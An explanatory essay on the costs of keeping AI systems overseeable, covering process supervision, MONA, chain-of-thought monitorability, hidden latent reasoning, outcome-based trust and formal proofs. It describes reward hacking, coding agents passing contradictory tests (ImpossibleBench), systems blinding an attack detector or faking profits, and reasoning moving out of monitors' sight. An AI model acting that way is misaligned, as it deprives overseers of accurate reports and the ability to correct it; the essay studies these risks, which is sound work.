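Process supervision, which trains a model on ratings of each reasoning step, gave more accurate results than training on final answers alone in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained one scoring model on these ratings and another on whether final answers were correct. For each test problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions, and each scoring model picked the one it rated highest. The step-trained scorer picked a solution with the correct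 answer for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the answer-trained scorer and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax because the method they considered safer also performed better.

The advantage arises because a rating for each line of a 20-line solution shows which line is wrong, while a wrong final answer does not. Where people can judge the steps reliably, their ratings add information, and a system that uses more information should do better. But the experiment used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model that wrote them, so the model could not learn what kind of step a scorer overrates.

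DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process supervision, which trains a model on scores for each step of its reasoning. Its report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, lists the method among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to establish whether a step was correct, because automatic ratings were not good enough and human ratings were too expensive at scale. Using a model to rate the steps also invites *reward hacking*, in which training raises the score without improving the work, and retraining the rater to prevent this takes more computation. Like Lightman and colleagues, DeepSeek found step ratings useful for ranking finished answers, but it concluded that they were not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

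DeepSeek rewarded its models for mathematics and programming answers that passed an automatic check, and for following a fixed format. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason from these rewards without first studying worked examples. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, but its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. To fix this in DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the model on example solutions and added a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred readable text.

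Step-by-step checking had improved accuracy, but within two years a leading developer, DeepSeek, left it out, partly because the tasks had changed. Rating a short solution to a competition problem takes a few minutes, whereas a reasoning model may write many pages and retract much of it along the way. Even a false statement can be worth trying as a step. DeepSeek did not publish a comparison using equal resources, though, and it warned readers not to take its failure as proof that the method can't work. Its experience shows that checking results took fewer resources than checking steps when a program could check the results automatically.

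### Rewarding only the foresight an overseer shares

In a long task, the more serious worry is that individually acceptable steps may add up to an unacceptable plan. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in *MONA* (2025), short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with rewards that arrive later. If *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the action at that step is reinforced according to

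*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

usually with less weight on later rewards. The system can therefore learn to make an odd first move because of a payoff 50 moves later, whether or not anybody understands the connection. MONA removes the later terms and puts the overseer's judgment in their place:

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will prove to be. The optimization is short-sighted because nothing that happens afterwards affects the credit for the action. The approval is far-sighted because the overseer considers the future when giving it. A system trained like this can make long-term plans, but only those that the overseer would have expected to work.

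Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project can start with plan A or plan B. The overseer expects A to be worth 6, and it is. The overseer expects B to be worth 2, but its measured result is 10. With enough trials, ordinary reinforcement learning settles on B, while MONA settles on A. If B is really worth 10 for a reason the overseer missed, MONA loses 4 by choosing A. If B scores 10 because it corrupts the measurement and is really worth nothing, MONA gains 6. MONA chooses A in both cases because the training cannot distinguish them.

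Farquhar and colleagues tested three settings: a programming task in which the model also wrote the tests for its code, a simulated review of loan applications, and a small grid world in which a program pushed boxes. In each, ordinary reinforcement learning found a multi-step plan that raised the measured reward in a way the designers did not want. MONA prevented these plans even though the overseer could not detect them and had no more information than the ordinary method did.

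The reward MONA gave up in these tests came from unwanted plans, so losing it lowered the measured score without making the system worse at the intended task. The designers had chosen tasks for which the overseer's foresight was good enough, so the experiments don't show how much a restricted system would lose if the best plan were one the overseer couldn't check.

AlphaGo Zero, for example, won at Go while playing less like a professional, so it would probably have been weaker if it had been trained under MONA with a professional approving its moves. The professional could approve surprising moves because similar ones had won before, but then results would influence the training again. MONA therefore lets developers choose how far to rely on results, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma Christiano described to Dai.

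### The monitorability tax

An auditor needs the chain of thought to reveal what the model is doing. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the chain of thought and tries to predict something about the first model's behavior, such as whether it took a forbidden shortcut.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures monitorability by multiplying two rates: the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor flags, and the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 80 percent of the cases with the behavior and clears 90 percent of those without it scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

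OpenAI's announcement *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some change the situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods and test whether a monitor can identify which one the model used. In nearly every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Monitoring also improved as models reasoned longer.

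To find out what developers give up by keeping a model's reasoning checkable, OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes, with the largest using about a hundred times as much computation in initial training as the smallest. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and programming, then compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This makes sense because a larger model does more calculation for each token, so more of its thinking can take place in the network, where the monitor can't read it.

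The smaller model needs more computation than the large one to reach the same score. If a developer instead spent that computation on letting the large model reason for longer, the large model would be slightly more capable than the small one. OpenAI calls this loss of capability the *monitorability tax*, and describes it as small compared with the large gain in monitorability.

The exchange applies only when the large model reasons briefly, so a developer who needs the large model's best performance cannot get it from a smaller one. Longer reasoning also makes users wait, and OpenAI left that delay out of its calculation. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. It also measured ability on the kinds of subjects the models had trained on, and the tax might be different for a model that runs a company's computer systems for a week.

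An overseer can also spend resources on monitoring only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, and let the monitor read the new reasoning. This helped, especially when the original reasoning was short. It helped less when the monitor could see only the model's reply to the follow-up, because the reasoning contained information that the reply left out.

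So far, readable reasoning has largely been a by-product of training for results. Two studies in 2026 examined how far developers can rely on that. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small open models with rewards for correct answers and tracked their monitorability over 800 steps. Most of the gains came early. When the models trained on mathematics alone, the monitorability score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps and never returned to that peak. When they trained on science problems, it rose by 0.06 early on and then stopped improving.

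Monitorability improved most consistently when the training data was a varied mixture that included *instruction-following* tasks, in which the model has to satisfy stated requirements. For the larger of the two models, the best score was 0.542 with a mixture that left these tasks out and 0.633 with one that included them. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following at the end of training raised it to 0.639. The same addition helped the smaller model more, raising its score from 0.420 to 0.566. Instruction-following is also useful in a product, so part of the expense goes toward something customers want. But training on it alone did not raise general ability, and the 600 extra steps add to development costs.

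Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relationship between ability and monitorability. As a model improved, it became easier to monitor in some subjects and harder in others. The gains in monitorability came mostly from models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the question, and the answers did not depend more on the written reasoning. A higher monitorability score therefore means that a monitor predicts better in these tests, but the written reasoning may still leave out much of what produced the answer.

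Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, asked whether developers could improve monitorability after something had reduced it. In one experiment they trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Companies have reason to do this because every token costs money. A language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for whether it was understandable and contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. The ratings fell as the reasoning got shorter.

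Anwar and colleagues rewarded chains of thought that carry information about the answer that follows. The model writes several responses to the same question, and the training compares each answer's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability after all the chains in the group. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four chains and an answer has a probability of 80 percent after its own chain and zero after the other three. The average is 20 percent, so the answer is four times as likely after its own chain as on average, and the reward is proportional to log 4. If the answer were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero. A further constraint keeps the relationship between text and answer close to what it was, so that the words keep their ordinary meaning.

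| Test | Rating before shortening | Rating after shortening | Loss recovered by retraining | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science test, giving up a fifth of the savings recovered more than half of the lost monitorability. The tradeoff was worse on competition mathematics, where giving up more than a quarter of the savings recovered less than a quarter of the loss. Performance on the mathematics and general knowledge tests stayed the same or improved. The monitorability ratings had fallen by less than a tenth to begin with, and they came from an AI judge rather than from people trying to catch real misconduct. Still, the experiment suggests that monitorability can be trained like other properties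 of a model, and that improving it can raise running costs moderately without reducing ability.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

The drawbacks of keeping reasoning checkable are tolerable largely because current models need to write their reasoning down. A model that could reason just as well without words would not have to leave anything for a monitor to read.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) defines the alternative. A model receives a question *q*, produces reasoning *r*, and then uses both to produce an answer. In an ordinary chain of thought, *r* is a sequence of tokens. In *latent reasoning*, *r* is a set of vectors (lists of numbers like those a network uses internally) that the model never turns into words. Some methods produce the vectors one after another, and others refine a whole set at once. Still others have no separate *r* and do the additional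 reasoning within the network's layers.

Language models could carry more information per step by reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of size |*V*| can carry at most log₂|*V*| bits, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for hidden vectors as *TgdB* bits, where *T* is the number of steps, *g* the number of vectors per step, *d* the number of entries in each vector and *B* the usable bits per entry. With 4,096 entries and one usable bit in each, a single vector could carry as much information as about 250 tokens. A model could also keep several possibilities open in a vector instead of choosing one, as it must when it writes a word.

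But this is an upper limit, and a model has to learn to use the capacity. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-2, an old and small language model, had its final hidden vector fed back in as the next input. On logic puzzles that require a search through many possible paths, reasoning in vectors was 97.0 percent accurate, compared with 77.5 percent for text, and took 14 steps instead of 49. On school mathematics, text was more accurate, at 42.9 percent compared with 34.1, but took 25 steps instead of 8.

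As of 2026, reasoning in hidden vectors instead of text still mainly saves time and computation. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), existing methods typically use only about 10 vectors, so they need much less computation than long written reasoning. Using more vectors does not reliably help. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds that the early steps form new ideas about the problem, while later ones increasingly reorder candidates that have already appeared and can rank a better one lower. Written reasoning has for years improved with length, so latent methods are at a serious disadvantage on hard problems. Many of them also learn from written solutions, so a developer who uses them still needs a model or a person that can reason in text.

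Leading developers are instead adding a little hidden reasoning to models that still write out their reasoning. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved GPT-6 Astra's performance with a technique that leaves less of its thinking visible. The technique, called *recurrent depth*, passes the model's calculations through some of the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, explains that this can reduce the computing power each request needs, and that OpenAI used it in only part of the model.

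Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means roughly how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it has to write something. GPT-4, from 2023, could not get far on a hard problem in one pass. Hashim points out that a model with at most twice its depth must therefore still write down much of its reasoning.

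Astra is therefore not evidence that hidden reasoning is replacing text. It is also not evidence that text is better, because OpenAI researchers said they had limited the model's recurrence to keep its reasoning legible. If more recurrence would have made Astra stronger or cheaper, that limit already imposes a monitorability tax, but OpenAI has not published its size.

Models may come to need less written reasoning even without new architectures. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought as their *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers try to lower it in nearly every new model. Some architectural changes also improve problem-solving without a chain of thought. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and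 training on text from other models can increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought. In 2025, it had seen no meaningful loss of monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs. By late 2026, it expected monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent, though it called both of its measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on LessWrong, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. In the experiments on model size, a developer could get a more monitorable system by choosing a smaller model that had to write out its reasoning. If the next small model can do the same work silently, that option disappears, and a developer who wants readable reasoning has to pay for text the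 model no longer needs. The correlation with perplexity does not establish how soon silent reasoning will be enough for tasks that now take hours.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has been tracking changes in the models it tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 2 that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

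## Judging by results when reasons cannot be checked

An overseer who can learn little from a model's written reasoning can still check the results of the system's past actions. The obvious response is to allow an unexplained action when similar actions have worked before. Surgeons have similarly relied on general anesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still only partly understand how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

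Christiano conceded to Dai that an overseer needs this kind of inference to stay competitive. But it brings back the danger of rewarding results, even if the overseer rates every action before its consequences are known. This is because the rating depends on what the overseer believes about earlier actions, some of which may only have appeared to work.

### When a track record is good evidence

Judging a system by its results is sound when the results come quickly, there are many of them, the system cannot easily influence how they look, and a single failure does limited harm.

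Christiano's essay on turning preferences into a reward describes how developers can carry out an action, show the overseer its short-term consequences, and only then ask for a rating. But they can't train a system by waiting 40 years for each result. The overseer has to forecast consequences that far ahead, and the quality of the forecast then limits the system's competence.

The same essay shows why one result is rarely enough. In its example, an overseer judges a cup of coffee by estimating how happy Alice will be in a year with and without it. The difference is tiny compared with everything else that affects her happiness. If coffee adds 0.01 points on a scale where other causes produce a standard deviation of 1, detecting the effect with reasonable confidence would take about 80,000 people who drank the coffee and 80,000 who did not. Christiano suggested asking the overseer to compare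 two actions directly, which may reduce the noise. But usually only one of the two can happen, so the overseer has to guess how the other would have turned out.

If a system can influence how its results look, even a long record of good results can fail to show that its method works. Suppose an overseer thinks a method is as likely to work as it is to only make results look good. If fake results always pass inspection, good results are equally probable in both cases, so even a million of them leave the odds at 1 to 1. If each inspection has a 10 percent chance of catching a fake, every good result multiplies the odds that the method works by 1/0.9, and 22 good results raise them to about 10 to 1. This calculation assumes that the inspections are independent, which is false if the inspector cannot detect a certain kind of fake and so misses it all 22 times.

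The limit on harm matters because a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. After *n* independent trials without a disaster, the chance of one per trial could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A thousand decisions without a disaster are therefore compatible with an average of about one disaster every 333 decisions. The stakes can also vary. Christiano pointed out that a user might pay one cent to change some decisions and $10,000 to change others. If the low-stakes decisions are far more common, they make up nearly all of the record, and the system's behavior in the high-stakes ones remains mostly untested.

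### Driverless cars

Driving is unusually well suited to being judged by results. When a driving mistake causes a crash, it usually does so within seconds. Cars cover millions of miles, and one crash harms few people. Crashes are also hard to hide, because people in any other car involved will know about them and American regulators require companies to report even minor crashes of driverless cars.

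Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 for human drivers. No overseer approved each maneuver, and a rule that allowed only maneuvers somebody had understood in advance would have kept these cars off the road. If people had driven the same miles instead, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes.

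Waymo did this analysis itself, although it used public data and methods from peer-reviewed papers. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The human rate also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, made its own count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that were probably serious enough to report to the police.

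Even 271 million miles are too few for Waymo to compare deaths separately. By the 3/*n* rule, a kind of accident that has never happened in that distance could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. The record also combines many versions of the software, and a new version has no record of its own. Waymo therefore decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using tests and a formal argument called a safety case rather than these figures. But waiting for certainty can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

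The benefit varies with the situation. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them the following May, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In July it began to bring them back, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* says that Waymo had listed more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones in a federal recall report in June. Potter also reports that on November 5, after the rides had resumed, three Waymo cars entered another closure, on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The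 next day, one tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Before the cars can return, the company must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, but it continues to test there with a trained specialist in the car. This lets it build a record on freeways while limiting the harm from mistakes.

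According to Waymo, the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, so it would not have appeared in the injury statistics. The regulator could act with little outcome data, before anyone was hurt, because people understand why a car should not be in a closed lane where a crew may be working. An overseer can do this only if it can recognize a mistake. If an AI system made comparable mistakes in designing a financial product or a drug, overseers might not notice them until they had caused harm.

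### The network that never seems to be attacked

Christiano used network security to explain to Dai how judging an AI system by results could go wrong. A successful attack on a computer network may leave no visible trace, whereas a driverless car can't easily conceal a crash. In his example, someone wants an AI system to protect a network and rewards it whenever there seems to have been no attack. The system looks for actions that will lead its overseer to conclude that nothing happened. It can block the attacks, or it can undermine whatever the overseer would use to detect them. Watching the system closely may not help, because data crossing a connection can look harmless and still cause great damage.

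Christiano noted that the same thing can happen with money. A system rewarded for acquiring resources can instead convince its owner that it has acquired them.

Dai objected that people can make this mistake without any AI. An engineer with an imperfect attack detector might try several defenses, find one that happens to mislead the detector, and use it everywhere because it seems to work so well. Christiano had already accepted that a person who used a very powerful search would face the same danger as one who used an AI system, though he thought that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves usually know why those decisions work.

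The amount of searching affects how far a track record can be trusted. Suppose one in 100 possible changes to the network really blocks most attacks, and one in 1,000 blinds the detector. An engineer who tries ten changes has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that blinds it. A training process that tries a million will find about a thousand, and will select them over real defenses because they score better. A real defense that stops 95 percent of attacks leaves the other 5 percent for the detector to report, while a blinded detector reports none. The same score can therefore be good evidence about an engineer's work but poor evidence about the product of a long training run.

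The system doesn't have to intend any of this. Dai pointed out that it might be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training would reinforce that line of thought because it earns a high reward. An overseer who searched the system's reasoning for a plan to deceive wouldn't find one.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, often do something similar on a small scale. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), using programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by departing from the instructions. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and the figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. But an overseer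 who saw only the test results would have counted every pass as a success.

Developers can make results harder to fake by measuring them in several independent ways. For example, an AI system that runs a power plant and earns a reward for the electricity it supplies could cheat by buying electricity and reselling it, or by tampering with the meters. People can anticipate both tricks and detect them easily by checking the plant's purchases and measuring the current with separate equipment. For many tasks, a good list of such measurements may be enough. However, the system could produce all the promised electricity and still do damage that nobody thought to measure.

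### An objection from measured outcomes

Christiano warns against relying on checkable measures with the example of a company run by A/B tests, which was ruined by damage the tests didn't measure. But developers also select outcome-optimized systems by what they can measure. Training a system on quarterly profit doesn't reward it for keeping the code maintainable or the customers loyal, except where this raises profit within the quarter. The example therefore applies to an outcome-optimized system at least as well as to a restricted one, whose overseer can use judgment in addition to measurements.

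One reply is that a measured result can depend on things nobody measures. A company's value after five years depends partly on its code and its customers' goodwill, so a system trained on five-year results could learn to protect both. It might even respond to early signs of decay that no engineer would recognize. AlphaGo Zero learned to value strong positions this way, though its training rewarded only wins. A system optimized for a broad measure taken late enough would be much less like the A/B-test company.

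Broad, late measures supply very few results to learn from. AlphaGo Zero had millions of games. A developer who ran 1,000 real companies for five years would have 1,000 results, and the economy those companies had learned to operate in would have changed by then. Developers can train on simulated companies, but a simulation contains only what somebody knew how to put into it or what a model learned from past data. Otherwise they have to rely on what a system learns from quick results carrying over to slow ones, and Christiano was unsure whether it would.

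His argument therefore holds only if outcome-optimized systems are better than the measurements that trained them, which they may be. A language model trained mostly to predict text has learned a lot about how businesses fail, and could use this knowledge to run one. But the unmeasured parts of the business would also have to affect which plan it chooses. Training on quarterly profit discourages this whenever a plan that neglects those parts earns more that quarter.

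Such a system can look better than it is. In a hypothetical example, a restricted firm makes $10 million a year. Its rival uses an outcome-optimized system and reports $12 million a year, but $4 million of that comes from using up goodwill and well-maintained code that were worth $20 million at the start. The rival really makes $8 million a year, but it appears to be 20 percent ahead for five years, until the goodwill and the value of the code run out.

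### Whether competition exposes false results

In the sixth year, the rival's reported profit drops to $8 million and everybody can see that the restricted firm is doing better. More generally, a firm has to pay wages, suppliers and lenders, and it can't do this with profit that exists only in its reports. If firms cannot fake solvency for long, competition should remove those whose AI systems only appear to make money, and any lead that lasts would be real.

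This correction may come too late. During the five good years, the rival reports $10 million more in total profit than the restricted firm. Investors who believe the reports may give the rival the money to cut prices or buy the restricted firm. A firm also loses ground to competitors only through losses it bears itself, so it can keep most of its lead if its accidents mainly hurt other people.

Christiano's answer goes further. He doubted that people could check even how much money they have, because a bank statement does not prove that they could spend it. He also noted that a system can go into debt to produce a visible gain.

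Clients can test whether their reported profits exist by withdrawing some of the money, but a small withdrawal shows only that a small amount was available. For many years, the American financier Bernard Madoff sent clients statements of profits that did not exist and paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. By the time the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the statements added up to about $65 billion. Clients had been able to withdraw money until too many of them asked for it at once.

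Still, most firms are harder to fake than an investment fund. A car manufacturer has thousands of workers and suppliers who will complain if they aren't paid, and customers who will notice if their cars don't arrive. An AI system could not easily deceive all of them for years about whether the firm has any money. If Christiano's answer means that ordinary business results will soon be meaningless, it seems too strong. It becomes more plausible if the banks, auditors and suppliers also rely on AI systems they can't check.

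His answer is much stronger as a point about control. A firm can be solvent and beat its competitors while its AI system misleads the owners about how the system is using the money. Competition removes firms that lack the resources they claim to have, but it doesn't reveal whether the owners can still direct those resources.

### The real advantage and the apparent one

Uncheckable knowledge gives a real advantage when someone other than the system can confirm its results. Waymo's cars crash less on city streets, and AlphaGo Zero won its games. In such cases, requiring an overseer to understand every action sacrifices much of the advantage, but the overseer can relax this requirement without much risk. It can accept a good record, keep measuring results independently, and withdraw permission when conditions change, as California did. The system then keeps most of the benefit, so competitors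 gain little by removing oversight altogether.

A system has no real advantage when it scores well by changing what the overseer sees or by using up something that nobody measures. An agent that passes a test without doing the task has not outperformed one that reports that the task is impossible. If a comparison between restricted and outcome-optimized systems uses the measurements that the outcome-optimized ones were trained on, it will count such scores as successes and exaggerate the restricted systems' disadvantage.

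It is hardest to tell whether an AI system has real knowledge or has only learned to propose what looks good when a decision happens once, takes years to play out or could be ruinous. A company deciding whether to merge with a competitor has no long record of similar mergers by the same system. The system may know that the merger is a good idea for reasons no one can check, in which case an overseer who refuses gives up the benefit of a good merger. Or it may have learned to favor plans that look good to boards of directors. The overseer would need some way to find out what the system knows, because waiting for the result means going through with the merger.

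## Giving the overseer the system's knowledge, and what that costs

An overseer who knew everything the system knew about the merger could judge it without waiting for the result. In the worked model, sharing knowledge raises the share of each option's value that the overseer can check, and when that share reaches 100 percent, the restricted system has no handicap. The several ways to share knowledge differ greatly in the resources they require and in how much of the gap they close.

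### Proofs a computer can check

A *certificate* lets a checker confirm that a result is correct without knowing how it was found. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if finding them took months. A mathematical proof is also a certificate, and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable language.

Checking a proof is easier than finding one because the checker doesn't have to choose the steps. If a proof has 50 steps, with 10 plausible moves at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, and whoever is looking for the proof needs good instincts to avoid nearly all of them. The checker follows one sequence and confirms that each of the 50 steps obeys the rules. The instincts may be knowledge that no overseer can check, but the overseer doesn't need them to check the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing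 one of the best jobs for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense and the model has to try again.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by AI, about 45 percent of them with code for the proof checker Lean. It later withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 290 theorems with code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves roughly 250 results that an overseer could accept without following the proofs or understanding how the model found them.

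Somebody still has to check that the code states the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a version that forgets to exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The checker would reject any attempted proof of that version, which would expose the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. For example, one of OpenAI's papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

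Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the list of basic building blocks for all finite symmetries. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. At 100 lines an hour, a mathematician would need 56 hours to read them. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had proved it. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

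The computer's part of the checking can also require a lot of hardware. Anthropic's AI agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Xena's author tried to check it on an ordinary machine, ran out of memory, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That is a lot of hardware for one person but little for a company that trains AI models.

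Proof checkers can have faults too. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that could have let a false proof through. A system trained very hard to get proofs accepted might find such a fault instead of a proof, just as a long search for network defenses may find a way to blind the detector. Also running the proof through a checker written by other people would make exploiting a fault much less likely to succeed.

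### Proofs about software

Certificates are also starting to cover everyday products. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, so they were impractical for most software.

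Programmers usually look for crashes by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. This can find crashes but can't rule them out. In the project, the researchers automatically turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

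No person will read all 180 million lines, or needs to. The proofs also don't slow the software down, because only the checker uses them. In Leike's terms, they add to the development tax and leave the performance tax at zero, though a new version of a library needs a new proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, which immediately offset part of the expense.

However, a library that never crashes may still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only a particular model of the software and a particular specification. They work for a company that sells verification, but they argue that AI-written proofs alone don't settle whether code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they find, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles (2026), in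 *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but has little confidence in the phrase "formally verified" on its own, because people use it for such different things.

Claude could also prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format, which defined correct behavior in advance. Nobody has written such a standard for a good merger. A company could formalize a few parts of the decision, such as whether the combined firm would stay within its lenders' limits. But if it approved any merger that passed those tests, it would repeat the mistake of the company run by A/B tests and lose whatever the tests left out.

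### Judging without an answer key

Where nobody can write a specification, the overseer needs judgment. Amplification is meant to add judgment by giving the overseer AI assistants, but this helps only if the assistants are good judges. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* on choosing between proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key.

Baig and colleagues had an earlier Claude model write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a preference from one pair matched the other pair's only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68 percent for preferences the researchers held with strong confidence. The final test keeps 92 comparisons in which the researchers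 were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77 percent of these.

The highest-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent. With 92 comparisons, guessing has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 was just under two standard deviations above chance. Almost every other model was closer to chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few comparisons, the test can't rank the models reliably.

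To see what this would mean for an overseer, suppose that the researchers' choices were correct and the comparisons were a random sample. In the worked model, a judge whose scores have a correlation *r* with true value picks the better of two options with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A success rate of 60 percent gives an *r* of about 0.31, and 77 percent gives about 0.75. A restricted system would get about 31 percent of the possible gain from choosing well if its overseer relied entirely on Fable 5, and about 75 percent if its overseer relied on a researcher. Both figures are probably too high, because the test leaves out close calls.

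The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers who set the answers had discussed the proposals with each other, while the models judged alone. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 comparisons between proposals that addressed different research questions. And the models were scored on whether they agreed with the researchers, so a model that noticed a flaw everyone else had missed would lose a point. This probably doesn't explain scores near 50 percent, since even a judge with superhuman insight should agree with experts about proposals the experts consider clearly bad. But no one can be sure, because the only standard is the researchers' opinion, and AI might one day have better judgment than they do.

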